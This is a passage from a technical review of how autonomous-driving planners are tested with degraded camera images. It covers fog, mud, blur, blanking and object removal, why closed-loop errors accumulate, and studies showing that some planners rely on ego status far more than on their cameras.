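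The study included only a handful of drives, and the synthetic tests used a shorter part of the street. The match between rectangles and mud could also be a coincidence, since a network this fragile fails under many perturbations. But few studies have run a synthetic test and its real counterpart on the same car, and in this one the two mildest-looking substitutes for rain did not reveal a serious problem.

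The second version of the network finished all 12 drives in bad conditions, compared with one for the original. The perturbed copies came from the same recordings, so extra roads can't explain the difference. But the training set doubled in size, and the perturbations probably included simulated raindrops and glare. More importantly, the network was trained and tested on one street. It may have learned to ignore dirt on a familiar route, which is much easier than driving somewhere new with a dirty windscreen.

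### Why driving can magnify an image error or absorb it

A simple model shows what happens when a car carries the result of one frame into the next. Let $e_n$ be the car's distance from the middle of its lane at frame $n$. In each frame, the network corrects a fraction $k$ of that distance, and the altered image adds an error $b_n$:

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n + b_n$$

Suppose there are 30 frames per second, and in each frame the network corrects 2% of the car's sideways offset while the altered image pushes the car 1 cm sideways. This example leaves out the heading and reaction delay of a real car.

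If the push is always to the left, the car drifts until the corrections balance it, at $b/k$ = 50 cm from the middle. If each push is to the left or right at random, most of them cancel, and the typical distance is

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{2k-k^2}} \approx 5\ \text{cm}$$

An offline test based on squared error would give the two perturbations the same score, although one moves the car ten times as far as the other.

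Offline scores understate the danger of a persistent fault, such as a fixed spot of mud, because the errors it causes accumulate as the car drives. Noise that changes with every frame mostly averages out, which may partly explain why impulse noise did so little harm in the simulators despite its effect on segmentation.

In *PerturbationDrive*, Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) describe a newer version of their perturbation library in which raindrops and snowflakes land on a simulated lens, slide across it and persist from frame to frame. The older effects altered each frame independently. The library can also place drops over the parts of the image that matter most to the network, which makes the test harsher but more like an adversarial one.

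The fraction $k$ represents the car's repeated chances to recover. If a single bad frame shifts the car by 20 cm, the network in the example removes half of the shift in about a second. Closed-loop driving can therefore correct an error that looks serious in an offline test.

But a perturbation can also reduce $k$. If it hides the edge of the road so well that the network corrects only 1% of the distance per frame, the steady push to the left moves the car a metre from the middle. If it completely hides the car's position in the lane, $k$ is zero, and the car keeps drifting by 30 cm every second. Recorded drives hardly test this, because the human driver kept the car near the middle of the lane, where little correction is needed. A perturbation can thus cause only a small offline error and still remove the network's ability to recover.

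A car also needs room to recover from a steering error. On the Passat's route, failures clustered in a few places, mostly around the turns. In some failures, the car took a turn too wide and hit parked cars while it was still correcting. On an empty road, the same steering might have counted as a success. A car also runs out of room sooner at higher speeds, since a given error in heading moves it sideways five times as fast at 100 km/h as at 20 km/h.

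The effect of altered images on driving also depends on how the car responds to steering. Udacity simulates wheel friction, while Donkey Car uses a simpler model that converts commands directly into movement. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is probably why their perturbations caused more failures in Udacity. This complicates the use of the newer library, which ranks 49 perturbations by the harm they did in 2,450 simulated scenarios and uses the ranking to guide an automatic search for failures. Because the ranking comes from DAVE-2 in these two simulators, another planner in another car might need a different one.

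Flicker doesn't always average out. Small errors to the left and right cancel because steering is continuous, but braking or going around an obstacle is a discrete decision. In the Passat's laser-scanner system, separate software detected objects and planned a path around them. Over the completed drives, it detected nearby vehicles at least 94% of the time, but it sometimes lost a vehicle for a few frames before detecting it again. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that this kept the planner from settling on a path, and that even a brief gap could cause a collision. A planner that kept detected objects in memory for a second or two would probably handle these gaps better.

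### Results for larger planners

DAVE-2 is tiny by current standards. Larger planners use images from several cameras, often taken at several moments, but most of the evidence about them comes from recorded drives, where the model's errors can't accumulate and it can't recover from them.

Liao and colleagues tested planners on their benchmark of corrupted nuScenes drives. The table below shows the share of planned paths that would have led to a collision, averaged over the three severities. UniAD and VAD are end-to-end planners without a language model, while the others use one. The researchers rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from their published descriptions.

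| Planner | Clean | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.56% | 1.18% |
| VAD | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.29% | 0.44% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18% | 0.29% | 0.22% |

Motion blur was worse than fog for the first two planners, but fog was worse for DriveVLM and RoboDriveVLM. A blur test would therefore overstate the danger of this fog for UniAD and understate it for DriveVLM. UniAD had the lowest collision rate on clean images but the highest under motion blur.

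In fog, UniAD's collision rate more than quadrupled, but its average path error, the usual measure, rose by only about a quarter, from 0.66 m to 0.81 m. A small sideways shift can put the planned path through a parked car even if most of the path stays close to the recorded one. OpenEMMA's steady results don't necessarily show good vision, because it also receives five seconds of the car's past speed and curvature.

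The size of the effect also depends heavily on which fog simulation is used. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested UniAD on nuScenes with the fog from a standard corruption library at its highest severity. The collision rate rose only from 0.29% to 0.32%, while snow from the same library raised it to 0.97%. The other study found that fog made UniAD about four times as likely to plan a collision, though the two studies report different collision rates on unaltered images, so their tests weren't quite the same. The library's fog had a larger effect on an older planner, ST-P3, raising its collision rate from 1.61% to 5.38%.

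*PriorEye* is a method for making planners less dependent on what the cameras can see at the moment. Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026), in *PriorEye*, give the planner stored street-level images of the road ahead, taken at 5-metre intervals along the next 100 m of its route. They tested it by laying pictures of dirt from a real camera over the images. The score combines safety, progress and comfort on a scale from 0 to 100:

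| Camera condition | Ordinary planner | Planner with stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Mild mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Under heavy mud, the ordinary planner lost 53.2% of its score and the planner with stored images lost 32.5%. Under mild mud, the ordinary planner lost only 5.8%, so here too the result depended on the choice of overlay. Stored images helped little under frost, where the ordinary planner lost 22.9% and the planner with stored images lost 21.6%. Stored images can show a stop sign hidden behind the dirt, but not a child who has just stepped into the road.

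The benchmark behind these scores, NAVSIM-v2, falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It scores a plan made from recorded images, then scores plans made from synthetic images of altered situations. This partly tests the planner's ability to recover, but its mistakes don't carry through a whole drive.

Fang and colleagues instead let the planner adjust itself while it drives. At each step, their method adjusts only about one in ten thousand of the planner's parameters to reduce uncertainty in its perception and narrow the gap between the car's predicted and actual positions. It discards any change that doesn't narrow that gap. Across six planners on nuScenes, the method undid an average of 30% of the increase in collisions under severe noise and 23% of the increase in fog.

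Tests on those recordings may overstate how well the method works. The car's actual position came from a human driver who could see the road, so the comparison pulled the planner towards good driving. When the planner is in control, the car goes roughly where the planner sends it. If a blurred image makes the planner steer towards the kerb, the gap between the car's planned and actual positions will stay small. Fang and colleagues give a closed-loop example from a simulator, in which UniAD hit a vehicle that cut in front of it and the adapted version finished the route. A tester would need many such drives, including some in which the planner's first mistake is a slow drift, to tell whether the method usually helps when the planner is in control.

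## Degrading the whole image to test whether a planner uses its cameras

The planner OpenEMMA had a steady collision rate in simulated fog, either because it handles fog well or because it barely uses its cameras. A tester can find out which by degrading the whole image, without trying to imitate any weather, and checking whether the planner's output changes.

### Comparing two runs on the same scene

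A planner computes its path from the camera images $I$, the ego status $e$, the route command $g$ and, in many models, random numbers that depend on a seed $u$. The tester runs it twice on the same scene and changes only the images:

$$\Delta = D\big(f(T(I),e,g,u),\ f(I,e,g,u)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the planner, $T$ is the perturbation, and $D$ is a distance between two paths, such as the mean distance between matching waypoints. The tester then averages $\Delta$ over many scenes.

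Ego status can enter a network in more than one place, which makes it hard to hold fixed or remove. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that UniAD and VAD used ego status to build their overhead view of the surroundings, even in versions whose planning stage didn't receive it. Removing it from the overhead view as well raised VAD's average path error from 0.72 m to 1.25 m.

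These tests also need to control for randomness. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran most of their tests with three seeds and compared two paths only if they came from the same scene and seed. Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, tested a robot-arm planner that normally draws random candidate movements and picks the best. They had it score the same 300 candidates with the clean image and with the degraded one.

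Running the clean image with several seeds also helps, because it shows how much the planned path varies by chance. If those paths differ by 0.3 m, a 0.3 m shift after blurring is within that variation.

Many studies publish only the distance between each planned path and the human driver's path. These errors still put limits on how far the plan moved. If $E_0$ is the average error on clean images and $E_T$ the average error on altered ones, then

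$$|E_T-E_0|\ \le\ \Delta\ \le\ E_T+E_0$$

This follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance between the two planned positions can't exceed the sum of their distances from the human's position. If the error is 1 m in both runs, the plan may have moved by anywhere between 0 and 2 m.

### Robust or blind

If $\Delta$ is close to zero for a strongly blurred image, the planner may be robust to the blur or may be ignoring its cameras. Image corruption never changes the plan of a planner that ignores its cameras, so such a planner would come top of any benchmark that rewards stable plans.

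The scene can also explain why a planner's path barely changes when its images are degraded. On an empty, straight road, a careful human driver would follow almost the same path for three seconds with eyes shut. A test made up of such scenes can't distinguish a planner that uses its cameras from one that doesn't.

### A planner that kept its path with blank images

Li and colleagues showed how serious this problem was in a widely used benchmark. They took a version of VAD whose planning stage receives ego status, and ran it on nuScenes with altered images from all its cameras. In separate runs, they kept the images and gave it a false speed. The following table shows averages over planning horizons of one, two and three seconds:

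| Change to the input | Path error | Planned collisions | Paths crossing a curb | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Snow | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% | 36.1 |
| Fog | 0.45 m | 0.30% | 2.78% | 34.3 |
| Glare | 0.44 m | 0.26% | 2.63% | 41.7 |
| Rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |
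| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, yet its path error grew by only 9 cm. By the inequality above, blanking the images moved the plan by at most 0.83 m on average, while setting the speed to zero moved it by at least 5.79 m.

Halving the speed reading led to almost the same error as raising it by half, and setting it to zero about doubled that error. Errors like these would arise if the planned distance were proportional to the speed reading. At a false speed of 100 m/s, the average error was 208 m.

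Some reliance on speed is sensible, since a car travelling at 10 m/s will be about 30 m further on in three seconds unless it changes speed. The comparison also understates the importance of the cameras a little, because a false speed gives the planner wrong information, while a blank image only removes information.

The images mattered more for safety than the path error suggests. With blank images, the share of plans with a collision over the full three seconds rose from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 to 62 of the 5,119 samples. The increase is probably not due to chance, though this is less certain because many samples come from the same drives.

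The main cause was that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually close to what the human driver did. Li and colleagues trained a small network that received only the speed, acceleration, turning angle and route command. Its path error was 0.35 m, slightly lower than VAD's. A larger network trained on the same drives can therefore eliminate most of its error without learning much from the images.

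Straight driving accounts for 87% of the evaluation samples, so the average error barely reflects mistakes in turns. An extra metre of error in every turn would raise the average by only 13 cm.

To check that VAD could use images at all, the researchers repeated the test on a version without ego status. Blanking its images raised the path error from 1.25 m to 4.33 m and planned collisions from 1.09% to 7.63%. This shows that the design can use cameras and that blanking the images is a strong enough perturbation to reveal it. The version that received ego status had learned to rely on the cameras much less.

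Even in the version without ego status, blanking left the overall share of paths crossing a curb unchanged, at 3.8%. In turns, the share rose from 9.1% to 17.6%, but on straight roads it fell from 3.1% to 1.7%, because the planner tended to go cautiously straight ahead. (The paper's table labels these two groups the other way round, but only this reading fits its text and its overall average.)

### Later tests on vision-language models

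Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found even less use of the cameras in a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on drives from nuPlan, a large planning benchmark, with camera images and a text that gave the car's current state, its past movement and its navigation goal. They then altered the images in two ways. One combined random cropping with Gaussian noise, and the other replaced the whole scene with a contradictory one. They also trained versions of the model without some of its inputs:

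| Model and input | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, original images | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Full model, cropped and noisy images | 91.86 | 90.79 |
| Full model, images of another scene | 92.36 | 92.27 |
| Trained without images or written reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Trained without the text about the car | 54.56 | 79.19 |

If a planner uses its cameras, a picture of the wrong street should do far more harm than a noisy picture of the right one, but here it changed the score by only 0.2 points. Song and colleagues conclude that the model's planning hardly uses vision. They report scores but not how far the plans moved, so the images could still have had small effects that the scores don't show.

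The model trained without images did well on this test, which supports a different conclusion, that a high score is no evidence that a planner uses its cameras. The closed-loop version has the same problem. The model without images did just as well there, and the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, found a clearer difference between open and closed loop. They tested Impromptu-VLA, a 3-billion-parameter model that receives one front image and text describing the car's state and its last three seconds of movement. They ran the open-loop test on nuScenes and the closed-loop test in NeuroNCAP, which simulates dangerous situations such as a stationary vehicle in the car's path.

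One of their perturbations, downsampling, shrinks an image and enlarges it again, which removes fine detail much as blur does. They also removed some of the tokens, the pieces into which the network divides an image before combining it with text. These are some of the results:

| Image | Change in open-loop error | Change in closed-loop safety score | Closed-loop collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 76.6% |
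| Downsampled by 50% | +1.6% | −5.3% | 78.0% |
| Downsampled by 75% | +2.3% | −27.2% | 83.9% |
| Downsampled by 90% | +2.6% | −31.5% | 85.0% |
| 90% of tokens removed by estimated importance | +5.8% | −6.4% | 75.5% |
| Replaced with random noise | +3.9% | −5.4% | 73.7% |
| Removed altogether | +7.1% | −14.6% | 79.3% |

Reducing the visual information never raised the open-loop error by more than 5.8%, and even removing the image raised it by only 7.1%, or about 2 cm. In closed loop, the stronger downsampling did serious harm, so the model was clearly using the image for something. Someone who ran only the open-loop test would conclude that the model was either extremely robust or nearly blind.

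The model wasn't using its camera images very well, however. It crashed in about three quarters of the drives with perfect images, so a perturbation had limited room to make its driving worse. The smaller changes may also be noise. Removing half of the tokens by estimated importance lowered the safety score by 17.4%, while removing three quarters of them lowered it by 5.0%. Shuffling large blocks of the image raised it by 8.0%. A drop of 5% is within this scatter, unlike the drops of 27.2% and 31.5%.

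He and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests partly to the feedback in closed-loop driving. But the two tests also used different scenes, and most ordinary nuScenes drives don't contain a vehicle stopped in the car's path. Scoring the model's first plan in each NeuroNCAP scene, before any feedback, would show how much of the difference comes from the scenes alone.

### Checks that separate the two explanations

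A tester who finds that blur barely changes a plan can add four runs to find out why. The following table shows what to expect from two extreme kinds of planner:

| Run | Planner that uses its cameras and copes with blur | Planner that ignores its cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | Little change | Little change |
| Blank images | Large change where the road bends or something is in the way | No change |
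| False ego status, original images | The images partly correct the plan | The plan follows the false values |
| A clear image of a blocked lane | Brakes or steers around | Continues |
| A blocked lane with blurred images, in closed loop | Stops in time | Hits the obstacle, as it does with clear images |

Blanking the images also provides a scale for judging weaker perturbations. Manalu and colleagues compared the effect of editing a model's written reasoning with the effect of blanking its images, and the same comparison works equally well for blur. Suppose blur moves the paths of two planners by 0.3 m each, while blanking moves the first planner's path by 3 m and the second's by 0.4 m. Blur then has 10% of the effect of blanking on the first planner and 75% on the second, so only the first has shown much robustness to blur.

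The four vision-language-action models in the study did use their cameras by this measure. Blanking the cameras moved the average waypoint by 2.4 to 3.3 m. That is well above the 0.83 m limit for VAD, although the figures aren't directly comparable because some of these models plan further ahead.

A false ego status is most informative when it is small and the images contradict it. Song and colleagues added a sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed, an error a planner should be able to detect from the images. The end of the planned path moved by 5.9 m on average, more than twice as far as the false velocity alone would have carried the car. A false forward speed is a weaker test for a model like Impromptu-VLA, because a single image shows little about the car's speed and the planner must rely on the speed given in the text.

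Measuring movement along the road separately from movement across it also helps, because a single average distance can hide differences between the two. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured both for Alpamayo 1.5, using 120 clips with real bends. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned position along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. For position across the road, most of this gap disappeared. The model therefore seems to take its speed mainly from the car's past motion, while the images matter much more for steering than for speed.

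Recorded driving contains few scenes in which a planner must use the image, because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle in their own lane at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes. In another dataset they found 273 moments with an object ahead, but most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and none required braking. Running a planner without cameras is a simple way to check a set of scenes. If that planner scores as well as the others, as happened on nuScenes and nuPlan, the scenes can't show whether a planner uses its images.

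For their closed-loop test, Cercola and colleagues chose 24 simulated scenes in which a vehicle ahead stops and the car has to brake. Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s compared with runs in which the other vehicle kept driving, but it still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes, with undegraded images. A tester who blurred the images and found a similar number of collisions might have concluded that the planner was robust.

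This result also shows a third reason why a plan might not change, which is that the model has information about the obstacle but the information has too little influence on the plan. A simple decoder could tell almost without error from the model's internal representation of the images whether an obstacle was there. The model was also able to brake. When the researchers gave its path generator the obstacle's exact position, without retraining it, collisions fell from 13 to zero. Better cameras or training on foggy images probably wouldn't fix this problem.

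A perturbation can strongly affect one stage of a planner and barely affect the next. In Lee and Zhang's tests with a robot arm, overexposed images changed the planner's internal representation more than twice as much as a normal step of movement does, but only about 8% of that difference remained in its predictions of what would happen next. Replacing the latest image with the previous one changed the representation much less, but 57% of that difference remained in the predictions.

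Their study also shows the limits of a small test. With 50 tasks per condition, the success rate fell from 60% to 50% with overexposure and rose to 66% with delayed images. The confidence intervals for all ten conditions included zero, but as Lee and Zhang point out, this doesn't mean that the degradations had no effect. To claim that blur doesn't matter, a tester needs enough scenes to rule out any dangerously large change.

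A planner can also score better just because it plans to move less. When VAD received a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost where it was, so it had the lowest share of paths crossing a curb in the table. Cercola and colleagues saw the same effect in VaVAM, which plans from video without ego status. Feeding it one repeated frame eliminated its planned collisions with obstacles, but only because its paths became too short to reach them.

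### Realistic images or controlled ones

A test of whether a planner uses its cameras doesn't need to simulate weather. Replacing the camera image with a black frame, random noise or a photograph of another city can show that the plan depends on the image. These replacements even have an advantage over photographs of real fog, which usually differ from clear ones in more than the weather.

A planner can change its plan sharply when its images are blanked and still not use its cameras in ordinary driving. It might have learned to stop whenever the cameras go black and otherwise to follow its speed reading, ignoring what the images show. The test can also miss a planner that does use its cameras. A developer may have trained the planner to fall back on ego status when the cameras fail, so it would respond little to blank images on a straight road even though it uses the cameras properly whenever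 they work.

Impromptu-VLA's safety score depended on which kind of unnatural image the model received. Noise and a missing image both remove the whole scene, but noise lowered the score by 5.4% and a missing image lowered it by 14.6%. Strong downsampling, which preserves some of the scene, lowered it about twice as much as removing the image. The coarse image may still look enough like a road for the model to misinterpret it and act on the mistake. A blank image is therefore not the worst case, and a planner that tolerates one may still fail on a degraded image.

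Replacing the scene avoids strange pixels, because every picture is a normal photograph. But the combination is still unnatural, because the speed reading comes from one drive and the pictures from another. Removing ego status from a model that has always received it also makes the input unnatural, as does giving it a sideways velocity that no car on a dry road would have. A large response may be partly due to the input being unfamiliar.

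Simulators can change one thing in a scene, keep the rest fixed and still produce a plausible image, but a result from one kind of rendered image may not hold for another. Cercola and colleagues trained a decoder on images from the CARLA simulator, and it could no longer tell scenes with an obstacle from scenes without one when they applied it to a simulator that reconstructs real streets. It worked better after retraining on the new images, so the information about the obstacle was still there in a different form. Editing a single object out of a real photograph is another compromise, and it can answer a more specific question than blanking the whole image.

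Gaussian blur is useful for this test because the tester knows exactly which detail it removes. Increasing $\sigma$ from 1 to 3 pixels almost erases stripes with an 8-pixel period but barely weakens those with a 40-pixel period. If the plan starts to change within that range, the planner probably depends on fine detail such as distant lane markings. If the plan changes only when the image is blank, the planner probably relies on large shapes, which the blur preserves but dense fog hides.

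## Covering or removing one object to find what the planner responds to

Blanking every camera can show that a planner needs its images, but not which part of them it needs. A planner that slows behind a braking car may be responding to the car, to a red traffic light above it, or to the queue in the next lane. To find out, a tester changes one object and leaves the rest of the picture alone:

1. Choose an object, such as the car ahead, and write down how the plan should change without it.
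2. Cover or remove the object in every frame and every camera that shows it. Otherwise the planner may still find the car in an older frame.
3. Run the planner again with the same ego status, route command and random seed.
4. Measure how far the planned path moved, and in which direction.
5. Repeat the run with a patch of equal area somewhere else in the image.

The last step is a control, in which the patch is placed on empty pavement instead of over the car. Suppose the planned path is 20 m long with the original image, 32 m with the car covered, and 21 m with the patch on the pavement. Most of the 12 m increase then comes from hiding the car, because the patch alone adds only about 1 m.

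The direction of each effect matters because opposite effects can cancel. Hiding the car might lengthen the plan by 12 m while the black patch, which could look like an obstacle, shortens it by 12 m. The plan would stay at 20 m even though the planner responds to both the missing car and the patch.

### From grey squares to whole objects

In the early 2010s, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used this method on an image classifier. They slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's confidence in the right answer at each position. A plot of these values is called an occlusion sensitivity map. If confidence in a dog's breed drops only when the square covers the face, the classifier relies on the face. The result depends on the size of the square, since in a road scene a small one hides only part of a car and a large one also hides the cyclist beside it.

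Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, removed whole objects instead. Their network watches about a second of video and predicts "Go" or "Stop". When it predicts "Stop", the software removes each vehicle and pedestrian in turn, reruns the network, and picks the one whose removal gives the highest score for "Go". The researchers compared these picks with human labels of what had made the driver stop or swerve. The following table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over ten rules for how closely the chosen box must match the labelled one:

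| Way of picking the object | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Highest attention weight | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Masking objects with high attention | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Removing every object in turn | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

Attention weights set how much each part of the input contributes at one stage of a network. In congestion they were a very poor guide to the labelled cause, although the researchers had to retrain a modified network to obtain them. The third row is their version of an earlier test, in which Kim and Canny used attention to propose regions and then masked each one to see whether the output changed.

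The labels describe the human driver's reason for acting, but the removal test is meant to find the network's reason, so these accuracies also depend on whether the two match. If the driver stopped for a cyclist but the network predicts "Stop" because of a parked van, identifying the van is correct for the network but is scored as an error.

Removing one object at a time can also miss a cause when another cause would have the same effect. Li and colleagues give the example of a car waiting behind another at a red light. Removing the car in front changes nothing, since the light is still red. Similarly, if three pedestrians are on a crossing, removing any one of them still leaves two to stop for. A tester can deal with this by also removing objects in groups.

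### A control of equal area

The Auto-JEPA planner receives four frames from a front camera, the car's four most recent positions and a route command. It predicts an "intent", a long list of numbers that represents the car's future path. It then retrieves the 300 most similar paths from a memory of 110,335 recorded ones, and other networks choose among them.

To test what the intent depends on, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-JEPA*, masked all visible road users in all four frames. As a control, they masked random regions with the same total area. They left the car's past positions and the route command unchanged, and measured the change in intent as

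$$\Delta = 1-\cos(\hat Z,\hat Z_m)$$

where $\hat Z$ is the intent from the original images and $\hat Z_m$ the intent from the masked ones. The change is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

Over 15,364 scenes, masking every visible road user changed the intent by 0.080 on average, compared with 0.027 for the random masks. The road-user mask had the larger effect in 71.1% of scenes. In the rest, about 4,400 scenes, it changed the intent no more than the random masks did.

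That isn't necessarily a fault. In many scenes the only road users are parked cars or traffic on the far side of a barrier, so both changes should be small and either may be larger by chance. If road users always had the larger effect in scenes where they mattered, and had it half the time elsewhere, they would need to matter in only 42% of scenes to produce the 71.1%. A random mask can also hide something important, such as a traffic light or the edge of the road in a bend.

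But the 28.9% may also include scenes in which the planner failed to respond to a car it should have braked for. To count these, a tester would have to sort the scenes, before running the planner, by whether a road user was in the way.

The control is also weaker than it seems because it matches the masks' area but not their position. Road users are mostly on or beside the road, while random masks often land on sky or buildings, so some of the threefold difference may come from where the masks are. A stricter control would use a road-user mask from another scene, which would have a typical shape and position but hide whatever happened to be there.

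The average change in intent also doesn't show whether the car would drive faster with the traffic hidden, because it has no direction and isn't a distance in metres. In the few planned paths the paper pictures, hiding an interacting car ahead moved the path substantially, while hiding a car alongside hardly moved it. The response was small in one scene of stop-and-go traffic, but the original plan there covered only 0.17 m.

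### When the planner reacts to the mask

The main objection to all such tests is that the plan may change because of the unfamiliar patch, whatever was underneath it.

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a benchmark that Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks as important, retrains the image classifier on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. The retrained classifier has seen such gaps in training, so a fall is more likely to come from the lost information than from the gaps being unfamiliar. The method doesn't suit checks of a finished planner, because retraining produces a different planner, which may have learned to do without the hidden object.

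Later work by Saachi Jain, Hadi Salman and colleagues named a related effect "missingness bias", in which blacked-out regions push a classifier towards particular wrong answers. In driving, the equivalent would be a black patch that makes a planner brake. A control patch of equal area measures this effect only where it is placed, so a control on a building may show no effect even though the same patch on the road ahead looks like an obstacle.

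Auto-JEPA's training included random erasing, applied with a probability of 20%, so its masking test is less open than most to the objection that masks are unfamiliar to the model. But this training may also have taught the model to ignore randomly placed masks in particular, which would lower the control's score and make the comparison look more favorable than it should.

Another approach is to choose a less conspicuous replacement for the object:

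| Replacement | What the planner receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey fill | A flat patch | Hard outline, possibly mistaken for an obstacle |
| Blur | A smeared copy of the region | A weak blur leaves the object visible |
| Inpainting | Software's guess at the background | Shadows may remain, and the guess may be wrong |
| Partial convolution | An image plus a map of pixels to ignore | Needs a network built for it |
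| New rendering without the object | The true background | Needs a simulator |

Blurring an object is gentler than covering it in black, but the blur has to be very strong to hide the object. A car 1.8 m wide at a distance of 20 m spans about 90 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A $\sigma$ of 3 pixels would erase small lettering, but reducing the contrast at the car's centre to 10% takes about 110 pixels, if the car is treated as a square. Even at that strength, the patch keeps a tint of the car's colour. Blur is therefore better for testing whether the planner depends on an object's details than whether it depends on the object.

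Li and colleagues compared black fill with partial convolution, which computes each value only from unmasked pixels. Neither was consistently better. In the version of their network that used only whole-image features and was trained on images with objects removed, partial convolution raised accuracy from 13.5% to 19.3% for crossing pedestrians but lowered it from 82.6% to 77.3% in congestion. They suggest that black fill works well enough when the object is large and close.

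In a scene with a group of pedestrians, using partial convolution to remove any one of them gave a high score for "Go", although the others were still crossing. The researchers suspected that the operation had also made the neighbouring pedestrians less visible to the network. When they inpainted each pedestrian instead, the scores for "Go" fell, as they should. This was a single example, but it shows that the method of removal can change the conclusion about an object.

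### Six planners with the pedestrian removed

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test with inpainting so far. The researchers removed pedestrians from real driving photographs, using software that outlined the person, widened the outline by 9 pixels and filled it with plausible background. They edited only the front camera's image, so they kept only frames in which no other camera showed the person.

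They also relit a copy of each frame to make it darker, bluer and noisier, like a picture taken at night. The pedestrian stayed in place, so they reasoned that the correct plan shouldn't change.

The researchers checked the edits with an independent object detector, which found the pedestrian in 100% of the originals, 8.5% of the images after removal and 89.9% of the relit images. The removal therefore worked in most cases, at least for a detector trained to find people, but a planner might still respond to a leftover shadow. The researchers also pasted inpainted patches onto empty road, which moved the plans only 5–17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. This control comes closer to answering the objection than a random black mask, because it measures the effect of the editing itself on a road.

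One study tested six planners on 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. Removing the pedestrian moved the plan further than relighting the scene did in only 4–23% of scenes, depending on the planner. A response counted as avoidance only if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least 0.5 m on average and added at least 0.5 m of average clearance.

The car was stationary in most of the recordings, and the right plan for a stationary car is often to stay put, so the researchers also gave the planners false speeds of 4 and 8 m/s. In 787 of the resulting cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the pedestrian. Only 15 of these (1.9%) contained real avoidance.

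Many of these cases combine a false speed with images from a stationary car, and a planner using several frames could detect the contradiction. But the avoidance rate was also 1.9% at the recorded speeds (one in 53 cases), though that sample is much smaller.

The researchers measured the planners in more detail on nuScenes frames. In the table, the safety gain combines four measures of collision and clearance on a scale from −1 to 1. The next column is the effect of removing the pedestrian divided by the effect of relighting.

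| Planner | Planned distance relative to the human's | Safety gain from seeing the pedestrian | Removal effect relative to relighting | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
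| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

A collision here means that the planned path meets the pedestrian's recorded path, even if the pedestrian was not visible to the planner. Collision rates hardly changed when the pedestrian was visible. DiffusionDrive had few collisions largely because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver, so it seldom reached anyone. SimLingo, trained in a simulator, planned to travel more than twice as far as the human driver. In the Singapore scenes where SimLingo's plan clearly responded to the pedestrian, it moved closer to the pedestrian 32 times and further away 13 times.

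The human driver's recorded path had a safety gain of 0.57 on the same scale, but this comparison exaggerates the gap between the driver and the planners. The gain covers only cases where the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of them, and almost any other path would do better in those cases. The same selection may also inflate the planners' gains, which makes their values of 0.10 or less look even worse.

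Relighting is a harsher comparison than an equal-area mask because it changes every pixel. A planner could respond sensibly to pedestrians and still have a ratio below 1 if darkness affected it more. Auto-JEPA's threefold response to road users therefore doesn't contradict the ratios of 0.23 to 0.47 here, since a relighting test might have given Auto-JEPA a low ratio too. The direction of the changes is still worrying, because DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster in the darkened images and its plans passed closer to the pedestrian.

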